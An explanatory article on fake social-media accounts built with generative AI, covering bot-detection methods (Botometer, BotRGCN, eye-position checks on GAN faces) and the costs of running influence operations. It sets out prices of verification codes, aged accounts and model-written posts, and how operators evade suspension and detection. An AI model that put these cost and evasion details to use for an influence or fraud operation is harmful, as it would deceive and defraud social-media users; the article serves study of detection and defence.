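# Fake social-media accounts made with generative AI, and whether bot detectors still catch them

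## Fake accounts, bots and the detectors that look for them

A fake account on a social network misrepresents who runs it. Its name, photo and life story are invented or belong to someone else. People run such accounts to inflate follower counts, sell things, defraud other users or promote a political position, and did so long before generative AI. Now an image generator can produce a photo of a person who doesn't exist, and a language model (a system trained on text that writes new text on request, such as those behind ChatGPT) can write the biography, posts and replies. Computer scientists have been building software to find automated accounts since 2010. Most of it was trained on accounts whose text was templated, copied or written by a person, so how much it still catches depends on which signals it uses.

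### Fake, automated, AI-generated

Whether an account is fake, whether software runs it and whether AI made its content are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Most combinations of answers occur in practice.

| Account | Fake? | Automated? | AI-made content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop owner who posts under her own name and has ChatGPT word the posts | No | No | Yes |
| A weather station that posts its readings by script and declares it | No | Yes | No |
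| A declared chatbot that answers questions with a language model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hired employee who types every post of an invented woman with a synthetic face | Yes | No | Photo only |
| A script with a stolen photo that reposts one politician | Yes | Yes | No |
| A script that has a language model write an invented person's posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tool that recognises AI-written text can be right about the shop owner's posts, but anyone who then reports her as a fake is wrong. The hired employee is human, so he keeps human hours and writes like a human, and software that looks for automation will not flag him. The photo may be the only sign that his account is fake.

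*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran on Twitter (now X) for a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. The accounts did not use generative AI. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations, songs and videos a day. Whenever the candidate posted, all of them retweeted him within minutes.

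A social bot, broadly defined, is an account run at least partly by software, whether openly or secretly. Some researchers use a narrower sense. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, single out deceptive bots, those built to impersonate people. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, found no agreed definition, partly because of "cyborgs", accounts run jointly by a person and a program. This disagreement affects detection because a detector trained on accounts that other people labelled as bots reproduces those people's definition.

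### How the generators produce faces and text

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other learns to tell such pictures from real photographs. Training continues until the second network mostly fails. GANs made the first wave of synthetic profile faces. The best-known face generator, StyleGAN, was trained on portraits that software had cropped and rotated to put the eyes at the same place in every frame, so the faces it generates are aligned the same way. It also gives users little control, because new random numbers produce a new face and there is no easy way to show the same person in a second setting.

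A diffusion model is trained to estimate the random noise that engineers have added to photographs. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and subtracts the estimated noise in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. The description can specify any pose, background or camera angle, so eye position is no longer a reliable sign of a fake. Newer systems can also show the same invented person in several scenes.

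A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program randomly picks one, usually one of the more likely ones. The same request therefore produces different wording each time, which makes searching for duplicate posts less effective. The text also tends to use probable words, and some AI-text detectors measure this tendency. Developers further train the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions but refuses some requests. If nobody checks a bot's posts, it may publish these refusals, which is how researchers found the fox8 botnet, a group of Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT.

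### Four kinds of evidence

A detector can use an account's photo, content, history and network. Photo evidence includes traces of a generator and copies of the same face under other names. Content features come from what the account writes, such as its wording, links and hashtags. Account-history features, which build up over time, are the account's age, follower counts and posting rate. The network is who follows, reposts and replies to whom. Coordination detection uses it to find fake accounts as a group through actions they share.

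Operators control some account features more easily than others. Katyal (2026) points out in *Account-history features for social bot detection* that operators can set the text, biography and photo at almost no cost, while nobody outside the platform can edit an account's creation date or past activity. Operators usually get around this by paying for an old account. Katyal's set of history features is a little broader than the name suggests, since it includes digits in the handle and whether the profile lists a location, both of which an operator chooses on the first day.

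Katyal treats an account's network of connections as something a language model cannot easily rewrite. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, treat it as easy to alter, because a language model can suggest whom a bot should follow or unfollow. They are describing different parts of the network. An account chooses whom it follows, but it has to earn, buy or coordinate its followers.

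### Measuring a detector

Suppose a moderator examines 100 accounts, of which 20 are fake. That share, 20%, is the base rate. A detector gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Genuine | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 accounts, 20 of them fake, and flags 16 of the fakes and 8 of the genuine accounts. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that are wrongly flagged, here 8 of 80, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score from 0 to 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.73. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 88%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because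 a detector that flagged no accounts would still be right about the 80 genuine ones and score 80%.

AUC is calculated from a detector's scores rather than its verdicts. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one fake and one genuine account, in which the fake has the higher score. The 20 fakes and 80 genuine accounts make 1,600 pairs, so if the fake scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the base rate or the threshold. For the same reason, a moderator cannot use it to work out how many flagged accounts are genuine.

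Most published figures of this kind come from a few shared collections of labelled Twitter accounts. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives the sizes of the three most relevant here.

| Benchmark | Year | Accounts | Labelled human | Labelled bot | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 2017 | 14,368 | 3,474 | 10,894 | Mostly researchers' checks; some purchased fakes |
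| TwiBot-20 | 2020 | 229,580 | 5,237 | 6,589 | Crowd workers |
| TwiBot-22 | 2022 | 1,000,000 | 860,057 | 139,943 | Software guided by 1,000 expert judgements |

Bots make up 76% of the labelled accounts in Cresci-2017, 56% in TwiBot-20 and 14% in TwiBot-22, so a precision figure from one does not carry over to another. The TwiBot-22 paper puts label accuracy at about 80% for TwiBot-20 and 90.5% for TwiBot-22, the latter measured against a held-out fifth of the expert judgements. TwiBot-22's labels come in part from seven classifiers trained on the other four fifths, so a new detector of similar design may score well partly by repeating those classifiers' mistakes. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) raises a more general objection to how such datasets are collected and labelled. All three datasets predate the release of ChatGPT in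 November 2022.

### Botometer: from features to a score

Botometer is the bot detector best known outside the field. Its first version, described in *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016), went online in May 2014. It is a supervised detector, meaning it learns from accounts already labeled as bot or human. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) explains how version 4 worked. The program fetched an account's 200 most recent tweets and tweets that mentioned it, then computed over 1,000 features covering the profile, friends, network, timing, language and sentiment. It made little use of photos, recording whether the account still had the default picture but not examining faces. The features went into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each vote "bot" or "human" based on a few features. The share of "bot" votes, after some adjustment, became a score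 between 0 and 1.

A single forest is poor at detecting unfamiliar bots because different kinds of bot have different distinguishing features. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, found that a lopsided ratio of accounts followed to followers helped identify fake followers, while the emotional tone of tweets was more useful for identifying political spambots. Version 4 therefore ran one general forest alongside a specialised forest for each type of bot, and used the result from whichever was most confident. If the general forest gave an account a bot score of 0.3, its confidence that the account was human was 0.7. If the fake-follower forest scored the same account 0.9, version 4 used that result because 0.9 was higher. Averaged over six test collections, two of which overlapped with the training data,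 recall rose from 42% to 84% and precision from 52% to 64%. More than a third of the flagged accounts were still labelled human in the test data.

Yang, Ferrara and Menczer warn that a score of 0.7 means only that an account looks more bot-like than one scoring 0.3, not that it has a 70% chance of being a bot. Botometer supplied that chance as a separate probability, which took into account how common bots were thought to be. In their example, 90% of accounts scoring above 0.96 are bots, and they call the other 10% a false positive rate. That 10% is 1 minus precision, not the false positive rate as usually defined. In the table of 100 accounts, the false positive rate is 10% and 1 minus precision is 33%, so the mistake matters to anyone setting a threshold.

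Botometer version 4 reached an AUC of 0.99 on its own labelled data, but its results in the field are much more contested. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no social bots among them. Botometer's makers had already complained of critics who pick small sets of accounts with high error rates and conclude that no detector works. A detector may separate typical bots from typical humans very well, yet most of the accounts it flags may still be human if the population contains few bots.

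### What BotRGCN adds

Botometer computes some network features, but it scores each account separately. A graph-based detector lets the accounts around a suspect change the verdict. In the design that Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, propose, a language model called RoBERTa first converts the biography and tweets into lists of numbers. The program joins these to six counts, such as followers and days active, and eleven yes-or-no profile settings. The result is a vector $x_i$ for each account $i$. A graph layer then updates it:

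$$x_i' = \Theta_{self}\,x_i + \frac{1}{|F_i|}\sum_{j \in F_i}\Theta_{F}\,x_j + \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{j \in G_i}\Theta_{G}\,x_j$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of accounts that $i$ follows, $G_i$ is the set that follow it, and each $\Theta$ is a table of weights that the program learns in training. The new description of an account combines its own features, the average features of the accounts it follows, and the average features of its followers, with separate weights because following and being followed mean different things. After two such layers, the description also includes information about neighbours' neighbours. An account whose own profile looks normal can then be classified as a bot because of the accounts around it.

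On TwiBot-20 the method reached 84.6% accuracy and an F1 of 0.87. A random forest that used only basic account metadata reached 81.9% on the same test, so the text and the graph together added less than three percentage points. The profile settings contributed most, and they included the verified badge, which X has since started selling. Botometer's accuracy in the same comparison was 55.8%, about the same as calling every labelled account in TwiBot-20 a bot.

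### The arms race before and after ChatGPT

Cresci divides the earlier history into waves. Until about 2011, bots had few connections and obviously mechanical habits, so simple counts were enough to find them. The next wave had fuller profiles and posted less repetitively, but its bots often followed one another, which made whole networks visible. Accounts like those in Rome appeared from about 2016, with stolen names and photos, many real followers, and a few malicious posts scattered among harmless ones. A classifier built for the middle wave failed on these accounts. In a crowdsourcing experiment, tech-savvy users spotted 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. When Cresci and Di Pietro's team checked, Twitter had suspended 73.5% of the fake followers the team had bought for the study but only 4.6% of the Rome bots.

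Researchers responded by looking at groups, since a thousand accounts that each look plausible are suspicious if they all retweet the same person within minutes. Operators adapted to that too. *What Does the Bot Say?* cites bots that strategically follow and unfollow accounts to confuse graph-based detectors. Content was already a weak signal before chatbots, because a bot could dilute its own posts with ones copied from real users.

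In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023), Ferrara warned that detection based on linguistic patterns might become even weaker, because it could struggle to separate a chatbot's text from a person's. The paper was a review with no experiment of its own. It drew on earlier work in which even expert readers had trouble identifying text from GPT-2, a much smaller model, and assumed that ChatGPT's text would be harder still to tell from a person's. Katyal gives the best reason to take the warning seriously, which is that bots' repetition and awkward syntax came from the crude templates operators had at the time, not from automation itself. Later experiments have measured the loss in detection performance. Ferrara proposed combining text with images, behaviour and network signals, which requires a great deal of data.

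### Old data, and a Botometer that no longer looks

In December 2022, USC Viterbi (2022) reported that academics could still collect historical and real-time tweets at no cost, but Twitter ended free research access in 2023. According to Archivarix's *X API v2 (official)* entry, X has charged $0.005 for each post read since early 2026, with no free tier. At that price, the 200 tweets that Botometer used to fetch for each account would cost $1, and the 88 million tweets in TwiBot-22 would cost about $440,000.

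*Social Bots* (2023) advises anyone who needs high accuracy to label accounts from the setting where they will use the detector, and to train it on those. Few can now afford to do this on X at scale, so researchers keep using the datasets they already have. The 2024 experiments in *What Does the Bot Say?* used the TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 datasets. Katyal (2026) used 2,432 old Twitter accounts and calculated their ages as of 1 January 2018.

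Botometer no longer scores live accounts. The Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University (OSoMe), which maintains it, has replaced the live service with an archive called Botometer X and released a new API for it in June 2024. According to OSoMe's *botometer* documentation, the archive returns scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, using a lighter model that considers only profile metadata. It therefore has no scores for accounts created after the archive closed, and its scores for older accounts don't reflect later changes of ownership. Users can obtain new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* entry. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* page lists two sister tools, BotAmp and BotSlayer, as unavailable.

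## What a convincing fake account costs, and which costs AI has cut

The number of fake accounts a detector faces depends partly on what they cost to run. An operator has to register each account, give it a face and a life story, write its posts and replies, supervise it, and replace it when the platform suspends it. Generative AI has made the face, life story and text very cheap. It has done much less to cut the cost of phone numbers and suspensions, and it doesn't supply an audience.

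A rough monthly cost per account is

$$C = \frac{S}{m} + nc + v$$

where $S$ is the cost of setting the account up, $m$ is the number of months it survives, $n$ is the number of posts a month, $c$ is the cost of one post and $v$ is the cost of supervision. Dividing $S$ by $m$ takes care of replacement. If an account costs $2 to set up and lasts half a month, the operator needs two a month and spends $4. The formula leaves out followers, whom a replacement account has to win again from nothing.

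### Registration

Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, so operators need a supply of phone numbers, and they can buy the codes on an open market. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers found 17 sellers and kept the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate prices from four of those ten at a time.

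A verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID, over the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Averaged across countries, a code cost $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok or LinkedIn, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

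A working account costs more than the list price of a code, because many codes fail. Platforms now block some of the numbers that companies issue in bulk. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If the operator pays for failures too, a $0.26 code works out to $1.24 per account at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one.

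Prices also seem to follow demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of codes rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They point out that Telegram and WhatsApp users can see which country a number comes from, so an operator needs local numbers, whereas few Facebook users would notice where an account was registered.

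AI has had no obvious effect on any of this. Platforms also check the device and network address that an account registers from, and AI doesn't provide those either. Some platforms ban the network address when a registration fails.

### Photo, biography and posts

Photos were never expensive, and the operators of the Rome botnet stole theirs. An image generator therefore saves an operator little money, but it removes the risk that someone finds the original photo under another name. It can also keep supplying new pictures of the same invented person. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, found that €10 could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos, so a picture costs less than a cent. A biography of a few dozen words costs even less.

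Posts used to be the expensive part of a fake account. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated what a post costs when a person writes it. The evidence was thin and almost all Russian, drawn from job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts for years, and a later outfit called Cyber Front Z. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. Drawing both at random from those ranges, Musser got an average of $0.44 a post, with extremes of $0.06 and $1.91. A 40-token post from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, cost $0.0024 at the list price of the time, less than a hundredth of Musser's average.

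An operator who cares about quality will have somebody check the drafts. Let $w$ be the hourly wage, $L$ the number of posts a person writes in an hour, $\alpha$ the number of drafts a person can check in the time it takes to write one post, $IC$ the model's fee per draft, and $p$ the share of drafts that are usable. The model saves money when

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

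Because $IC$ is very small, this condition is approximately $\alpha > 1/p$. Someone who can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Musser put $\alpha$ between 2 and 10, based on studies of programmers working with AI, and found an average break-even at $p = 0.25$, with a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.51. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, the operator saves about $3 million on ten million posts, or a little over two-thirds of the writing cost. The estimated savings range from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because little is known about wages and output.

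Musser's figures don't account for the quality of the writing. Troll farms used to have to hire people who wrote English well to get fluent posts, but a language model produces fluent English at no extra cost.

### Suspension, replacement and aged accounts

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also have the best recent figures on how long cheap accounts last. Between September and November 2025, they published 126 harmless posts from 28 of their own fake accounts on seven platforms, bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for them, and identified 30,011 accounts that supplied this engagement. Five weeks after the purchase, the platforms had removed 50.4% of these accounts on average, compared with 13% in the 2024 test and about 20% in 2021.

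That 50.4% is the simple average of seven very different rates. The Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of the accounts and X 82%, but Instagram only 22% and TikTok 4%. If removals continue at a constant rate, an account lasts about three weeks on X, seven weeks at the average rate and more than two years on TikTok. These estimates are rough, because accounts that deliver likes in bulk are more conspicuous than a carefully run persona, and they had already survived for some time before the researchers bought anything. User reports made little difference, since no platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the team reported.

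The same team found ready-made accounts selling for about 1 euro cent on Instagram and X, 9 cents on Facebook and 72 cents on VKontakte. Most of these accounts cost less than the average verification code for the same platform, so they are presumably the lowest grade, which sellers register in bulk wherever codes are cheapest.

An operator who wants an account to last can buy an older one with a history, which many detectors also rate as less suspicious. According to the University of Cambridge, small sellers resell existing accounts or build them up by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Facebook Page named Kenya Watchtower that posed as a Kenyan news outlet. The Page was originally named "Farmtown5", and OpenAI took the name change as a sign that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. In the NATO test, accounts that could already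 run advertisements cost more than ordinary ones, especially on YouTube.

By the formula, an aged account that costs ten times as much as a new one is worth the money only if it lasts ten times as long or comes with followers that the operator can use. AI has made aged accounts cheaper to produce, though the seller still has to wait for them to age. Three months of ten posts a day is 900 posts, which would cost $396 at Musser's rate for human writers and about $2 at the GPT-4 price.

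### A thousand accounts for a month

An operator running 1,000 accounts that each post ten times a day would publish 300,000 posts in a 30-day month. That rate is plausible, since OpenAI found one set of instructions in 2026 for posting 20 times a day from each fake account.

This estimate assumes that each account costs $2 to set up. That includes $1.24 for a US phone number at the lower success rate, and $0.76 as a guess for the network address, a share of a device, and the generated photo and biography. At the average removal rate in the NATO test, an account survives about 1.6 months, so set-up and replacement cost $1.25 a month per active account.

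Musser's figure for human writers is $0.44 a post. The GPT-4 price of $0.0024 for model-written text is deliberately old and high; GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, already cost a thirtieth as much in 2023. Checking a draft costs about $0.09, averaged over Musser's range for $\alpha$, or $0.12 per usable post if a quarter of the drafts are discarded. In the last column, nobody reads the posts before publication, and one employee manages all the accounts for 160 hours at $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's wage range.

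| Monthly cost of 1,000 accounts | People write every post | A model writes, people check every post | A model writes, one employee supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and replacement | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Text | $132,000 | $960 | $720 |
| Checking and supervision | Included in text | $35,400 | $875 |
| Total | $133,250 | $37,610 | $2,845 |
| Per account | $133 | $38 | $3 |

With human writers, text makes up 99% of the total cost. When a model writes the posts and people check them, the total is much smaller, and the checkers' wages make up 94% of it. Set-up and replacement become the largest item, at 44%, only when the operator stops checking the posts. But at $0.024 a post, Musser's upper estimate for operators who run a model on their own hardware, text would cost $7,200 and again be the largest item. Text also costs more when a bot reads a long conversation before replying,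 because it then uses more tokens than the 40 it writes.

Removing accounts quickly therefore raises an automated operation's costs proportionally much more than a troll farm's. If accounts last three weeks instead of seven, the automated operation's bill rises by about 61%, to $4,580, while the troll farm's rises by 1.3%. But $4,580 is very little for a government or a successful fraud.

Unsupervised posting is technically possible. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used a language model to write posts and image generators to illustrate them, then published the results on all seven platforms without human intervention. Operators may not want to do this, however, because unchecked posts exposed the fox8 botnet.

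Companies that run language models can make a campaign more expensive by banning its operators. Musser assumed that each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the operator's only alternative is human writers, the company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make the model not worth using. If the operator can switch to a slightly worse model that anyone can download, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 (range $44,000 to $3 million) to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts.

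Some operators switch to other AI models when one provider blocks them. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI associates with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also linked an influence operation exposed by its competitor Anthropic to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

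### Was text the bottleneck?

If producing text was what held operators back, a fall from $133 to $3 per account would seem decisive. At Musser's rates, 10,000 posts a day would take 50 to 250 writers working a full shift, and few groups could hire that many. Roozenbeek argues that generative AI also lets bots adapt their messages to the accounts they are talking to, making bot armies "more persuasive and harder to spot".

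Others think that registration and reaching an audience were always the main limits. In a report by Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said AI increased operators' output and improved their translations but didn't help with their main challenge, distribution. Musser partly agrees, noting that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than writing for them.

Judging by the Cambridge prices, the cost of registration probably wasn't what limited operators. Even in Japan, 1,000 codes cost about $5,000, a small part of what human writers would cost for a month. Operators who need local numbers for WhatsApp or Telegram pay more, but still not much.

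Operators can cheaply buy engagement that makes a post look popular, but not an audience that the post might persuade. The NATO team received about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views on its ordinary posts. Its report gives the price as €252, but elsewhere gives the same sum as the cost of a separate advertising test, so a price per like would be unreliable. The accounts that delivered the likes belonged to commercial bot operators and mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and other products.

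### What operators used AI for, and who saw it

If text had been the bottleneck, operations that use language models should now be reaching larger audiences. OpenAI rates the operations it disrupts on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform without spreading, to 6. Category 4 means mainstream media have carried the material. Seven of the operations come from four OpenAI reports published in 2026: the February report on malicious uses, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* and, in October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

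| Operation and report | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone, February | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader on trial in Argentina | A few hundred followers per Facebook Page; some articles on regional news sites | 4, low end |
| No Bell, February | Articles and posts about African politics | About 3,000 followers on one Page, almost none on three others; articles on African news sites | 4, low end |
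| Fish Food, February | Posts and batches of comments for a Russian network | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | 3, top end |
| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, June | Comments and cartoons about US technology policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most Telegram channels | 3, low end |
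| Dark Clark, October | Internal reports | News coverage, according to the operators | 5 |

The operations that spread beyond their own accounts did so through news sites or accounts and channels that already had followers. Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America, was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its staff used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), but much of what their front organisation published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

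Fish Food comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its main user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. That is reasonable, though six tweets is a small sample. Views also differed by a factor of about 2,600 and follower counts by only about 700, so something else must have contributed.

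The Chinese status reports illustrate staffing and account replacement in a large operation. They mention 300 operators in a single province and thousands of accounts, many of them fake. In the campaign against Takaichi, platforms took down almost 200 accounts within days, by the user's own count. Most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. If the reports are accurate, this operation employed hundreds of people even though it had cheap text from local models.

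All this favours Nimmo's view, but OpenAI's cases are a skewed sample. They include only operations that somebody caught, so one that reached millions of people without attracting an investigator would not appear. OpenAI can see what an operator types into ChatGPT, but not what the same operator does with a local model. The company also has an interest in finding that its product made little difference.

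An account without followers can reach people by replying to somebody who has them. In an analysis for the NATO report, Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, describes newer fakes that leave short, relevant comments in several languages under posts by journalists and influencers, where the host's audience can see them. Of 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% as fake. Relevant replies have to be written one at a time, so writing was a bottleneck for this tactic, and a language model removes it. However, the analysis gives no figures for how many people read the comments, and the 22% depends on Cyabra's own classifier, whose results its analysts checked.

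Lowering the cost of conversation probably makes the most difference in fraud, since a scammer needs long exchanges with a few hundred people rather than a mass audience. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the victims. On Telegram, some replies were automated and staff used ChatGPT to help with others, and a "mentor" then pressed the victims for payments. The scammers' own messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. They found their targets through paid advertisements on social media.

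## Checking the profile photo

For a few years, moderators could recognise many synthetic faces because StyleGAN placed the eyes in the same position in each image. Diffusion models don't do this, so moderators now depend on visual inspection and on image-detection software, which performs much worse on pictures from social media than on most of its test sets.

### The eye-position check

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, turned StyleGAN's regularity into a score called GANEyeDistance. Face-recognition software finds the centre of each eye and expresses its position as a fraction of the picture's width and height. If the software finds exactly one face, the score is

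$$G = \frac{\lVert L - L_{GAN}\rVert + \lVert R - R_{GAN}\rVert}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $L$ and $R$ are the positions of the left and right eyes, and $L_{GAN}$ and $R_{GAN}$ are their average positions in 10,000 GAN faces from a company that sells them. The double bars mean straight-line distance. Two points in a square with sides of length 1 are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the division keeps the score between 0 and 1. A picture with no detected face, or with several, scores 1.

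Yang and colleagues flagged every picture that scored below 0.02. On a 400-pixel profile picture, that means the eyes are on average within about 11 pixels of their expected positions. This example uses illustrative coordinates of (0.38, 0.48) and (0.62, 0.48) for the expected positions.

| Photo | Left eye | Right eye | Distances | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN face, slightly distorted by uploading | (0.39, 0.48) | (0.62, 0.49) | 0.010 and 0.010 | 0.007 | Yes |
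| Holiday snapshot | (0.45, 0.35) | (0.58, 0.36) | 0.148 and 0.126 | 0.097 | No |
| Real portrait, centred by chance | (0.37, 0.47) | (0.62, 0.47) | 0.014 and 0.010 | 0.009 | Yes |
| GAN face with a tenth cropped off every edge | (0.35, 0.475) | (0.65, 0.475) | 0.030 and 0.030 | 0.022 | No |

The method flags the third photo, which is real, and misses the fourth, which is AI-generated. Both errors occur because it measures only the position of the eyes.

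### How common GAN faces were in 2023

To test the score, Yang and colleagues assembled TwitterGAN, a collection of 1,420 accounts that they knew had GAN faces. They gathered the accounts between November 2022 and January 2024, some from a Twitter user who tracks fake accounts.

| Group | Accounts | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| astroturf | 1,066 | Retweeted the same set of accounts, including Elon Musk and Fox News |
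| elon_watch | 246 | Replied to people with forged screenshots of Musk's tweets that led to scam sites |
| chatgpt | 67 | Posted replies written by ChatGPT |
| sunday | 18 | Amplified one user's tweets |
| blue_check | 11 | Bought Twitter's paid check mark |
| bart | 5 | Spammed hashtags and links to YouTube and Tumblr |
| ind_acc | 7 | Belonged to no group |

BotometerLite, a lighter version of Botometer, rated 75.2% of these accounts as likely bots, so about a quarter would have passed its check for automation. By December 2023, Twitter had suspended every account in the astroturf group but only 14.9% of the others.

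At the 0.02 threshold, the eye check caught all 10,000 of the company's faces and 99.4% of those in TwitterGAN. The researchers then ran it on a random sample of active accounts, 254,275 users who had tweeted on 1 June 2023, and it flagged 1,181. Two of the researchers examined each flagged picture and agreed that 113 were at least likely to be GAN faces, including 54 that were highly likely to be.

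Between 54 and 113 of the 1,181 flagged users had GAN faces, so the check's precision was about 5% to 10%. GAN faces were so rare that at least nine in ten flagged users had an ordinary photo, even though the check wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the accounts without a GAN face. Among all 254,275 accounts, the prevalence of GAN faces was 0.021% to 0.044%. Yang and colleagues estimated that this came to at least 8,537 to 17,864 accounts on a typical day.

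In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) got a somewhat higher figure from a much larger sample. They collected 14,989,385 profile pictures in March 2023, excluding Twitter's default image. A fast face detector discarded the 57% in which it found no face or only a small one, and a neural network classified the rest.

The team trained this network on faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows a new StyleGAN2 face each time the page loads, and on real photographs from Flickr. They first uploaded both sets to Twitter as profile pictures and downloaded them again, so that the network would learn from images Twitter had resized and compressed. They added pictures from the accounts with the most followers, assuming popular users seldom use synthetic faces.

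To set the threshold, the team took a random tenth of the collection and labelled the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures by hand, with help from GAN inversion. This method searches for the input numbers that make StyleGAN2 reproduce a given picture, which works almost perfectly for faces StyleGAN2 generated but less well for real ones. The team judged 725 pictures fake and 185 real, and was unsure about 90. At the chosen threshold, the network missed about 3% of the fakes, and 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real. These rates exclude the 90 unsure cases, which were presumably the hardest.

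The network flagged 7,723 pictures, or 0.052%. On the same collection, the eye check missed 440 generated faces whose eyes were out of place. Yang and colleagues had used eye position as one of the signs for choosing which accounts to include in TwitterGAN, so the 99.4% recall on that dataset is probably too high. Ricker and colleagues put the share of false alarms in the Yang study at 85.86%, apparently by adding the 54 and the 113. The 113 already include the 54, so the share is at least 90%.

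Both prevalence figures are from 2023 and are lower bounds, because neither method covered faces from other generators and the eye check misses photos that have been stretched, tilted or cropped. Users can crop a photo unintentionally by zooming in while uploading it. The eye check also doesn't work on diffusion images, which have no fixed eye position. It is still useful for old accounts and for batches of suspicious accounts whose photos line up when a moderator overlays them.

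### Image detectors outside the laboratory

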